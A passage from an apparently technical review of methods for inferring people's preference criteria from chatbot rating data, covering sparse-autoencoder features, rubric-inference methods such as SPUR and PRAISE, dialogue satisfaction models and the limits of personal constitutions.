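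On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. Movva and colleagues then ran the same description and checking steps without the autoencoder. When they used the 32 embedding numbers that varied most, 12.7 passed. When they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, only 4.9 did. The autoencoder clearly helps, but raw embedding numbers still passed about 40% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a feature corresponds to one clear concept.

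Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the method to choices made by three language models and found a similar gap. The sparse autoencoder's features were easier for people to read, with reliable descriptions for 18 of 32, compared with four from PCA. But the PCA features predicted the models' choices slightly better.

Movva and colleagues also repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, and again with a different random seed. Most of the example features they matched across runs, such as refusing to give harmful advice or asking for clarification, are similar. This is reassuring, but they ran this check on only one dataset.

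### From a coefficient to a win rate

Raters' choices enter only in the third step. For each described feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression,

Pr(rater chooses A) = σ(α + βz + γx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here z is the feature's value and x is the difference in word count between the responses, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Including x keeps a feature from seeming predictive merely because it correlates with length. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of similar length.

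On Community Alignment, the average coefficient across raters for "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list" is −0.37. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^(−0.37), or 0.69. (The paper has "log-odds" here, but the factor applies to the odds.) If raters would otherwise choose A half the time, they now choose it 41% of the time.

The paper reports a much larger effect for the same feature, a change in win rate of −48 percentage points. This figure compares pairs in which A has more of the trait with pairs in which B does, holding length constant. The feature is active in only 16% of pairs, so its value is usually zero. If the active values were all about the same size and balanced between A and B, each would lie 1/√0.16 = 2.5 standard deviations from zero. Going from −2.5 to +2.5 changes the term βz by 5 × −0.37 = −1.85, which lowers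 the win rate from 72% to 28%. This 44-point drop is close to the reported 48. The same calculation gives +38 points for direct, practical suggestions and −25 for cultural or spiritual reflections, and the paper reports +36 and −25.

These figures give a rough estimate of a criterion's accuracy. If lists win 74% of the time and prose wins 26%, a gap of 48 points, then "prefer lists" would be about 74% accurate on the 16% of pairs it covers. Used alone, with a coin toss for the rest, it would predict about 54% of choices correctly. A feature can therefore change the win rate a lot but add little to prediction.

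### What a dataset can show

A choice between two responses can't reveal a preference about anything they share. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, which are the ways paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the choices.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about values, but their responses came from different sources. PRISM's came from many language models, some of which avoided controversial subjects. The features found in PRISM mostly concern style and willingness to engage, such as whether a response gives substantive information about abortion, mentions being an AI or declines to offer an opinion. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model instructed to vary the values, and its features are more about content, such as luxury, technology, outdoor activities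 or local traditions.

PRISM participants had few chances to choose between luxury and budget travel, and Community Alignment raters had few chances to penalise a refusal. If expressed preferences suggest that the first group cares about neutrality and the second about practical advice, the difference may therefore partly reflect the options each group was given. Developers can find such gaps in the options before they pay any raters, because the first two steps don't use the raters' choices.

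Some measurable differences between responses don't clearly affect which one people prefer. On Chatbot Arena, only seven of the 22 features with reliable descriptions predicted votes to a statistically significant degree. Whether a response was creative or factual, for example, made no clear difference. On Community Alignment, 29 of 31 such features predicted votes, but its raters weren't necessarily more particular. It is the largest of the datasets, so even small effects reach significance.

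### Preferences that conflict

Across the datasets, raters prefer direct, relevant answers, and they prefer structured formatting to paragraphs. Most other preferences depend on the dataset, and the sharpest conflict is over refusals. On Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request has the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 points, and the researchers found that voters often chose toxic content over an appropriate refusal. On HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety research, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points.

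To compare datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues picked 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini apply their written descriptions to 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured responses that were critical and emphasised bad consequences, while Community Alignment raters disliked them. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena but hurt on PRISM.

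These conflicts are real, but they don't show that the groups hold opposite values, because the groups did different tasks. Chatbot Arena visitors wrote their own requests and presumably wanted them fulfilled. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF comes from paid workers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The Reddit data consist of comments written by people, and one comment counts as preferred if it received at least twice as many upvotes as another. A criterion inferred from any of these datasets reflects the task as well as the people who did it. Mixing the datasets to train one reward model, which is common practice, can therefore teach it contradictory criteria.

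### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues tested how much information the features retain by using them to predict choices. They compared the results with those of two less readable predictors, a logistic regression on the full embedding differences and a reward model fine-tuned from Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They scored each predictor by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pair in which the rater chose A above one in which the rater chose B. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. AUC differs from accuracy. For example, a reward model with an AUC of 0.769 on Community Alignment was right about 69% of the time.

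| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

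The paper's figure of 67% is the average of the five percentages in the table's last column. Dividing the features' average gain over chance (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) gives about 65%. Both calculations are legitimate, and the difference between them is unimportant next to the range of the five percentages, from 30% to 93%. On Chatbot Arena, a few features predict votes almost as well as the reward model, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what it picks up.

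About two thirds of the average gap between the features and the reward model is already present in the full embeddings, before the autoencoder compresses them, so a better autoencoder could close only part of it. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a conference abstract on the same approach, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in embeddings.

The scores in the table measure how well the features' numerical values predict, not how well the written descriptions do. No language model applied the descriptions to new pairs, as an executor applies a constitution. The descriptions match the values only loosely, so they would probably predict less well. An AUC of 0.672 is therefore not a reconstruction accuracy and can't be compared directly with the percentages reported for *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

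### Two methods compared

Movva and colleagues also compared the two methods by counting how many of each method's top ten criteria significantly predicted the choices in five datasets, after controlling for length. They tested each method's criteria separately and then all twenty together, which shows whether a criterion adds anything to the other method's list. Each cell lists the sparse-feature method's count first.

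| Dataset | Significant separately | Significant together |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 vs 4 | 7 vs 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 vs 5 | 7 vs 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 vs 7 | 7 vs 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 vs 8 | 4 vs 8 |
| Reddit | 10 vs 4 | 9 vs 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 vs 28 | 34 vs 21 |

The sparse features did better overall, though not on PKU-SafeRLHF. Part of their advantage comes from avoiding repetition, since overlapping criteria are less likely to both be significant in the same regression. *Inverse Constitutional AI* ranks criteria one at a time and can keep near-duplicates, as its constitutions about verbosity showed. A count of significant criteria doesn't show which list would predict new choices better, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

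The sparse features also included narrower criteria, such as a dislike of luxury recommendations, while *Inverse Constitutional AI* produced broad ones, such as answering the question directly with specifics. On Chatbot Arena, the older method's ten criteria omitted the preferences for unsafe responses and for headings, lists and bold type.

The second omission is not inherent in the older method, though, because the preference for numbered lists was missing only from the shorter list. In the earlier search for biases, the method's criterion favouring numbered lists had an accuracy of 62% and a coverage of 46% on Chatbot Arena. The corresponding sparse feature is active in 45% of pairs and raises the win rate by 19 points, equivalent to an accuracy of about 60%, so two very different procedures gave similar results.

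Three machine learning researchers from outside the team also rated 47 significant sparse features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers judged whether the phrase describing each feature was clear and worth exploring, but not whether it matched the feature. They also didn't rate criteria from any other method, so the result can't show that sparse features are easier to understand than those criteria. Movva and colleagues separately compared features with the reasons that some Community Alignment raters wrote.

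A third approach has a language model list reasons for choosing each of two options, without guessing why anyone made a particular choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 scales, then finds a direction in the embedding that matches each scale. In two experiments, each with about 450 people, preference models restricted to these directions predicted new choices about moral dilemmas and films better than models restricted to random directions.

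For chatbot responses, the 15 scales captured only 6% of the variation in embedding differences, or 14% of what the best possible 15 directions could capture. Starting from reasons evidently leaves out most of the ways responses differ. Many of those differences, such as minor changes of topic, may not matter to anyone, which is an argument for starting from reasons.

### What the features miss

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics or code. They expected correctness to dominate choices on these questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it, since a right and a wrong solution to an equation can differ in only one digit. The filter makes the remaining analysis more sensible, but it prevents the method from finding correctness, which may be an important criterion. In *Feedback Forensics*, factual correctness was the third-strongest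 trait on Chatbot Arena.

The autoencoder also never sees the prompt. The researchers justify this by reporting that adding the prompt's embedding to the regression raised the average AUC only from 0.703 to 0.704 on the five datasets in the table. But this test could hardly have produced a larger gain, because both responses in a pair have the same prompt and the researchers had assigned the labels A and B at random, so the prompt alone can't help predict which response wins. The prompt matters only in combination with the responses, as when people want brevity in an email but not in a song.

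When the researchers added terms that combine prompt and response, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain over all the datasets was below 0.01. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a neural network on prompts and responses together. Features from this network predicted language models' choices with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for sparse features that ignored the prompt. But at most six of the network's 32 features had reliable descriptions. The network also learned from the choices themselves, so the improvement may not be due only to including the prompt.

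Even a feature that predicts well can have a poor description. On Reddit, a feature described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while one described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. In PRISM, a feature for a neutral tone without first-person opinions raises the win rate by 5 points, while one for a neutral tone without personal opinions lowers it by 8. The numerical features in each pair must differ, but the descriptions don't show how, so someone trying to follow both as criteria would not know what to do.

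Other research has found descriptions that are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature inside a language model that identified places in Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Movva and colleagues' check on held-out pairs should catch errors this large, but not the subtler confusion in the Reddit and PRISM examples. They recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

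### Would something simpler do?

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether sparse autoencoders help with prediction. On 113 classification tasks, adding classifiers built on sparse features to a toolkit of standard methods brought no consistent improvement, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. The preference results were similar, with an ordinary regression on the full embeddings beating the sparse features on all five datasets, so there is no reason to use the autoencoder for prediction alone.

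A more serious worry is that the features may not correspond to real structure in the data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, even though they reconstructed the data fairly well. On data from real language models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting point. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

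Movva and colleagues combine two of the three types that did badly on the artificial data. Their task is much easier, though, because they look for 32 features in lists of 1,536 numbers, whereas each of Korznikov and colleagues' networks had to find 3,200 in lists of 100. The criticism still gives reason to expect that the method will favour common differences and may miss a rare one that matters a great deal when it occurs. It also suggests putting a partly random autoencoder through the same description and prediction tests, a useful baseline that the preference paper lacks.

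Some researchers build sparse features directly into reward models to get a good score that people can partly explain, rather than a short list of criteria. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced SARM, which computes a response's score as a weighted sum of sparse features from inside a language model. A developer can change one feature's weight without affecting the scores of responses that lack that feature. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 68.4 when the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer, so training the autoencoder did help here. However, the feature descriptions can still fit their examples poorly. The example passages for a feature labelled as ethical considerations include a routine offer to answer more questions.

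*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a response's internal representation aligns with 256 directions selected from an autoencoder, and trains a small network to turn those measurements into a score. It picked the better response in 90% to 94% of pairs on three tests of safety and truthfulness. With randomly chosen directions it still reached 88% to 93%, and with the full representation it did as well or slightly better. The selected directions had a small advantage when the team used the reward models to filter training data for a chatbot.

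## How are criteria for judging a whole dialogue inferred?

The methods so far compare two responses to the same prompt. A conversation often comes with a single rating and no rejected alternative. Suppose a user spends five turns planning a trip with a chatbot and then rates the conversation 2 out of 5. Four of the answers may have been good, while the other put the hotel in the wrong city. The rating doesn't identify the bad answer or show what a better conversation would have looked like.

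The missing alternative makes criteria harder to find, because separate conversations differ in topic, user and the difficulty of the requests. If people give high ratings to conversations about train times and low ratings to conversations about three-week itineraries, "gives short answers" will look like a good criterion even if nobody cares about length.

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares several ways of collecting judgments, including marking each response and rating the whole conversation at the end. Both kinds of score depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because the pool of crowdworkers changed. Asking raters to compare two whole conversations, as the HUMAINE dataset does, should reduce this problem because a strict rater will judge both strictly.

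A conversation also includes the user's replies, which a pair of responses lacks. A user who writes "perfect, thanks" has all but stated their judgment. Such replies make ratings easier to predict, but they can make the resulting criteria much less informative, as explained below.

### Learning the weights

Researchers were working on this problem long before chatbots. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to work out what matters to users of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone timetable services. Researchers choose the possible measures in advance, and the users' satisfaction ratings determine how much weight each one gets:

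performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ).

Here κ is task success, the chance-corrected rate at which the system and the user exchanged the right information, such as the departure city. Each cᵢ is a quantity that counts against the dialogue, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The function N rescales every measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the weights are comparable. A linear regression on the ratings then finds α and the wᵢ.

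Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 imaginary users of two train timetable systems. System A gets the details right more often, with an average κ of 0.83 compared with 0.66 for system B, but its users go through 27 repair utterances on average, compared with 10. The regression gives

performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs).

Two users both got the right train. One user's dialogue had ten repair utterances and scores 0.83 by this formula, and that user gave a satisfaction rating of 4. The other user's dialogue had half a repair, because a single utterance both corrected a mistake and supplied new information. It scores 1.43, and that user's rating was 6. System B has the higher average score, 0.44 compared with −0.44, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

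The two measures account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The researchers made up the data, so this figure illustrates the method and is not evidence about real users. They also warn against applying a formula derived from one task to another.

In the example, the total number of utterances dropped out of the formula, partly because its correlation with the number of repairs was 0.91. When two measures are this closely correlated, as also happens in real data, it is hard to determine by regression whether users dislike long calls or dislike being misunderstood.

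*Schema-guided user satisfaction modeling for task-oriented dialogues* presents a later method that estimates how far a system met each of the user's requirements and learns how important each requirement is. Like *PARADISE*, the method learns weights but doesn't write new criteria.

### Learning the wording

Language models made it possible to infer the criteria themselves. In 2024, Lin, Neville and colleagues introduced SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). It infers a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a conversation, from conversations labelled by whether the user was satisfied. The method has three steps.

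In the first step, extraction, a language model reads a conversation and its label and gives reasons for the label. For example, a user might leave a debugging chat after the assistant has suggested three times that they restart the program. Given this chat and the label "dissatisfied", the model might answer that the assistant repeated itself and never found the error.

The model then summarises the reasons from many conversations into two rubrics, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. *RUBICON* (2024) applies a similar approach to debugging chats. One of its criteria for dissatisfaction is that the assistant repeats the same diagnostic steps without adding anything new or more specific, and one for satisfaction is that the assistant provides a code snippet to illustrate the solution.

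To score a new conversation, the model applies both rubrics and subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of how well chatbots match their users' expertise, uses this measure on a scale from −100 to 100.

In SPUR, a language model both discovers the criteria and annotates conversations with them, and the final score is computed by subtraction. None of the three steps tests individual criteria against other conversations. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, removing that kind of test hurt performance more than any other change.

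A discoverer that reads one conversation at a time also has nothing to compare it with. *BoRP* (2026) shows a model a group of high-scoring conversations and a group of low-scoring ones, and asks it to derive a rubric from the differences. This partly makes up for the lack of a direct comparison, but the groups may differ in topic or difficulty as well as quality.

### SPUR as a baseline

Two later studies compared SPUR with other methods, and it did badly in both. However, both tested it on judging individual turns, and it was designed to judge whole dialogues.

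*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAISE, a method that tests every criterion. GPT-4 proposes criteria for recognising a satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied user, such as "User expresses gratitude". A cheaper model writes five example messages that fit each criterion, such as "Thank you so much!" An embedding model then measures how similar these examples are to the user's actual message, and the criterion's score is the total similarity.

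A logistic regression predicts satisfaction from the scores. Criteria that improve its predictions on a validation set go on a list of effective ones, and the rest go on a list of ineffective ones. GPT-4 receives both lists before it proposes more criteria. After training, PRAISE doesn't need a language model to write or judge anything, so it takes little compute to run.

Kim and colleagues tested PRAISE on three datasets of 1,000 conversations each, about tasks such as making bookings or choosing a film. The table gives the accuracy for individual turns. ASAP is an earlier neural network that learns from the labels without written criteria.

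| Dataset | Always guessing the most common label | SPUR | ASAP | PRAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWOZ | 40% | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| SGD | 48% | 48% | 64% | 66% |
| ReDial | 50% | 56% | 63% | 66% |

On SGD, SPUR is hardly better than always predicting the same label. But SPUR has only two labels, "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", so Kim and colleagues had to treat scores close to zero as neutral. They suggest that a method for whole conversations may not suit single turns. The comparison with ASAP is more informative, because it shows that written criteria can match or slightly beat a network that gives no reasons.

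*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from the people who had the conversations. The 115 Chinese-speaking participants planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with an AI assistant, then rated each of its responses from 1 to 5. The main test covers 6,474 responses rated by 90 of them.

Users were satisfied with 84% of the responses in the full dataset, rating them 4 or 5. A method that always predicts satisfaction would therefore be 84% accurate but find none of the responses that left users dissatisfied. *CAUSE* describes the same imbalance in other satisfaction benchmarks. Because of this imbalance, Wang and colleagues report how well each method finds the responses rated 3 or lower, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of these responses that a method flags with the share of its flags that are correct,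 and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Correlation with ratings | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Model given a few examples | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Model given a general rubric | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Score the user gave to the most similar past turn | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Model given a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The SPUR-style rubric has the best F1 of the methods that use no information about the individual user. This is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every response dissatisfying would score about 0.27 if the test set has the same balance as the full dataset. The rubric's correlation is low partly because the researchers had to convert its two possible verdicts into scores of 3 and 4. All the language model methods in the table use Qwen3-8B, a small model.

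The method in the last row writes criteria for each user. A model compares the responses a user rated 3 with those rated 4, and those rated 4 with those rated 5, then describes what makes a response acceptable or excellent to that person. The method uses ratings only from other kinds of task, so it might use the user's ratings of recipes and gifts to predict their ratings of travel plans. A final step adjusts the predicted scores to fit the range the user normally gives.

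In a smaller test with 20 users, F1 rose from 0.05 without the summary to 0.35 with it, and to 0.41 with the adjustment. However, the summary also records the user's average rating and how often the user gave each score. Copying the score of a similar past turn gives a correlation of 0.33 without any criteria, so much of the correlation may come from knowing how generously a user rates. The higher F1 is stronger evidence that the written descriptions help.

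### Fixed questions, personal weights

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) returned to the approach of *PARADISE*, in which people choose what to measure and data determines the weights. They wrote eight questions about aspects of a dialogue such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and a ninth about the user's overall satisfaction. Most answers are on a scale from 1 to 4.

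GPT-3.5 reads the dialogue and answers each question separately. Instead of recording only its top answer, the researchers record the probability it gives to every possible answer. A response of "probably 3, but maybe 2" therefore counts differently from a confident 3. These probabilities form a list x, which goes into a small neural network. For rater a, the first layer computes

z₁ = σ((W + Wᵃ)[1; x]),

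where W contains weights shared by all raters, Wᵃ contains adjustments for this rater, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Another layer works in the same way, and the network then outputs the probability that this rater would answer 1, 2, 3 or 4. The average of these answers, weighted by their probabilities, is the predicted rating. The network can thus learn that one rater seldom gives a 4 and that another cares a great deal about citations.

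For training, 24 raters judged 250 computer-generated dialogues about technical support, which produced 741 sets of ratings. Thirteen of the raters later held and rated 223 real conversations with the systems. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction in those conversations.

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answer to the satisfaction question | 0.14 |
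| The same answer, adjusted for each rater | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, with the same weights for everyone | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, with personal weights | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the rater's own answers to the eight specific questions | 0.72 |

Asking more questions and learning personal weights each helped, but doing both worked much better than either alone. Removing the question about whether citations were present lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, but removing the one about redundancy made no real difference.

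The last row suggests that the eight questions cover much of what satisfied these raters, and that GPT-3.5 was bad at answering them as the raters would. A stronger model might close some of the gap. But the rater's overall verdict may also have influenced their own answers, since someone who liked a conversation may rate everything about it highly. In the computer-generated dialogues, which several people rated, a network without personal weights reached 0.48 with the rater's own answers and 0.36 with other raters' answers. The verdict's influence could explain part of that drop, as could real differences in what people noticed.

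Hashemi and colleagues also report that their method explains about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction, because it roughly halves the typical error. This is hard to reconcile with their correlations. For the computer-generated dialogues, the correlation is 0.40 and the standard deviation of the ratings is about 0.82. Predictions with that correlation must have a typical error of at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or 0.75, but they report an error of 0.40. They may have calculated the correlation differently, for example within each rater, but until that is clear, the three-quarters claim is unreliable.

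An advantage of learning only the weights is that people know what they asked. But a fixed list of questions leaves out whatever nobody thought to ask, and the network's outputs can stop corresponding to the questions as worded. For example, GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy had almost no correlation with the raters' answers (0.03). The network predicted the raters' redundancy answers better, with a correlation of 0.28, but it used GPT-3.5's answers to all nine questions, so its prediction is no longer simply a judgment of how redundant the dialogue was.

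### Criteria that give the answer away

The criterion "the user thanks the assistant" can predict satisfaction, but it doesn't explain what the assistant did well, because users say thank you out of satisfaction or politeness. Suppose that 50 of 100 users were satisfied, and that 30 of the satisfied users said thank you, compared with 3 of the others. Predicting satisfaction when the user said thank you, and dissatisfaction otherwise, would be right 77 times out of 100.

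Statisticians call this leakage, meaning that the predictor contains information that comes from the outcome it is supposed to predict. Testing on held-out judgments doesn't reveal the problem, because satisfied users say thank you in new conversations too. The criterion will pass the test for the same reason it fitted the original data.

Criteria of this kind are common in published rubrics. The satisfaction rubric in *RUBICON* includes "The user expresses gratitude towards the assistant, indicating successful resolution of the bug", as well as the one about code snippets. PRAISE compares its criteria only with the user's messages, so it can learn that "User declines with 'No'" is a bad sign but has no direct way to identify what was wrong with the declined response.

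In one example from Kim and colleagues, an assistant tells a user that the requested dates aren't available and offers to check others. The user says no and thanks it. PRAISE classifies the user as satisfied, with "User says 'Thank you'" as the strongest reason. That label may well be right, but a developer who wants to improve the assistant learns almost nothing from it.

Criteria about users can also be ambiguous. "User requests additional information" appears in the same paper both as an example of a strategy for satisfaction and as a reason for predicting dissatisfaction. A follow-up question can mean that the user is interested or that the answer was incomplete.

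Whether leakage is a problem depends on the purpose. *Speaking the Right Language* uses SPUR to estimate how satisfied people were in past conversations, so their reactions are legitimate evidence. But a chatbot choosing between two possible replies can't see how the user will react to either, so only criteria about the replies themselves can help.

### Hiding what the user said next

The simplest remedy is to cut off the conversation at the response being judged. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) had people rate a system's utterances without the user's next message and then with it. The raters agreed with one another much more when they could see the message. This suggests that the user's reaction strongly influences an outsider's verdict, though the raters might have agreed more because they understood the user's request better or simply copied the user's opinion.

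*Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) made a similar comparison with crowdworkers and language models, and the follow-up message affected the ratings of both. Which messages to hide from raters also depends on what they are judging. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), raters judged a response's relevance without seeing the user's next message, but saw it when judging the response's usefulness. An outsider can often tell whether a film recommendation fits the request, but not whether the user had already seen the film.

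In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the model reads the conversation only up to the response, so the SPUR-style rubric can't use the user's reaction, such as a later thank-you. This may help explain the rubric's poor results, but the small model and the change from whole conversations to single turns could also be responsible. Running the same rubric on the same conversations with and without the users' reactions would separate these explanations.

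Cutting off the conversation still leaves clues in the earlier messages, which contain the user's reactions to earlier responses. A user who has already corrected the assistant twice, for example, is probably unhappy. The ratings can also reflect hindsight. Wang and colleagues' participants rated each response only after the conversation had ended, when they already knew whether the advice had helped.

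Ignoring the reactions would also waste information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted mistakes in good responses and asked models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's complaint. One type of mistake was a missing crucial detail. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive users would lack the condition that restricts it to them, so it would delete everyone. The larger of two models fixed 86% of the mistakes without a complaint and 96% with one. The smaller model fixed 43% without a complaint and 78% with one.

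The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the mistake. A language model judge, which saw both revisions but not the complaint, preferred the correct one in 55% of these cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one, with ties counted as failures. With complaints from real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%, but these are less reliable because human checks often disagreed with the automatic decisions about which revisions had solved the problem. Still, the results with planted mistakes show that a complaint can reveal a fault that a model misses when it reads only the responses.

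It therefore makes sense to show users' reactions to the discoverer but hide them from the annotator when testing the criteria. A complaint about the database command could lead to the criterion "prefer commands that affect only the records the user asked about". The annotator can apply that criterion to a new response before anyone has replied to it.

The discoverer would still have to decide which complaints apply to other people. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback a noisy learning signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as ones that should affect how a chatbot answers everyone who asks the same question. Many of the others expressed a personal preference, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

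## Can one person's criteria be inferred from a few choices?

A chatbot should give only vegan recipes to someone who eats only vegan food, but not to everyone. Personal criteria like this are harder to find than a crowd's, because most people supply only a few choices. If a person has made nine, about 9% of worthless criteria will match at least seven of them by luck. A narrow criterion that applies to 18% of pairs will come up only once or twice in nine choices, too seldom to show whether the person cares about it.

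The problem is worse for models that predict choices from embeddings. Wojtowicz and colleagues use embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a model may have to learn 4,096 weights from only 20 choices. Many sets of weights will fit all 20 choices, and the model could fit 20 coin tosses just as well. People avoid this problem by using background knowledge. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, an observer may guess that the student wanted small classes, but won't suspect a preference for names early in the alphabet.

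Pooling many people's choices provides more data but hides their disagreements. If 82 of 100 raters prefer lists and 18 prefer paragraphs, the pooled criterion is "prefer lists", which is wrong for those 18 people whenever format decides their choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how length, relevance, refusals and other features affected people's ratings of the first responses in a conversation, then used those pooled weights to predict which of two later responses each participant preferred. The predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. With so many pairs, this small advantage over chance is real. Disagreement between people may only partly explain why it is so small, because both responses in each pair came from the same model and may have differed very little.

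A prediction that ignores the individual can still be hard to beat. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model could do this just by picking the more popular story. If 70% of people prefer story A, always picking A will match a random person 70% of the time, while two random people will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In this example, a personal constitution has to be right more than 70% of the time, not just more than 58%, to show that it has captured something about the individual.

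### Constitutions for two users and two groups

Findeis and colleagues made an early attempt at personal constitutions with two Chatbot Arena users, picked because their preferences differed. The users had made 9 and 12 choices, from which the researchers inferred three criteria each. They changed the prompts to make the criteria more specific to each user and the executor less reliant on its own preferences. Each constitution improved GPT-4o's predictions for the user it came from but worked less well for the other user.

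Findeis and colleagues conclude that the constitutions capture individual differences, but the experiment can't show this because it held out no choices for testing. If a user picked responses by tossing a coin, the algorithm could still find three criteria that matched most of the nine tosses, but those criteria would probably do no better than chance on another user's choices. The researchers acknowledge the risk of overfitting and accept it because they wanted to explain these choices, not predict new ones. Their personal constitutions are therefore possible explanations of 21 choices, and nobody has tested them on any others.

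The same team also tried to explain differences between groups in PRISM. Participants born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7B higher than participants did overall. For this group, the researchers used 30 pairs in which a participant preferred Mistral's response, and the resulting constitutions favoured concise responses. Participants born in another region had ranked Llama-2-7B lower than participants did overall. For them, the researchers used 80 pairs in which a participant rejected Llama's response. The resulting constitutions were more varied but often favoured more detailed descriptions.

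Again, the researchers had no separate pairs for testing. Because of how they selected the pairs, Mistral wins all 30 in the first set and Llama loses all 80 in the second. A criterion can therefore score perfectly just by recognising Mistral's style. If Mistral's responses tend to be shorter, "prefer the concise response" will do well no matter where the raters were born. To find out what is distinctive about the group, the researchers would also need pairs in which its members rejected Mistral, and similar pairs from everyone else. The two sets of pairs involve different models, so the poor performance of each constitution on the other group's pairs doesn't show that the groups disagree.

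Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation of a group's choices supports a prejudice. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution.

Even with very few choices, researchers can run a fairer test by leaving out one choice, inferring criteria from the rest, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every choice. The result for a single person would still be weak evidence, but averaging over a few hundred people would make even a small improvement detectable.

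### One personal weight

A method needs less data from each person if it takes its criteria from the crowd and learns only how much each one matters to the individual. Movva and colleagues did this with Community Alignment, which identifies its raters by number and includes many who judged a large number of conversations. For feature j and rater a, their model is

Pr(rater chooses A) = σ(α + βⱼₐzⱼ + γx), with βⱼₐ drawn from N(βⱼ, τⱼ²).

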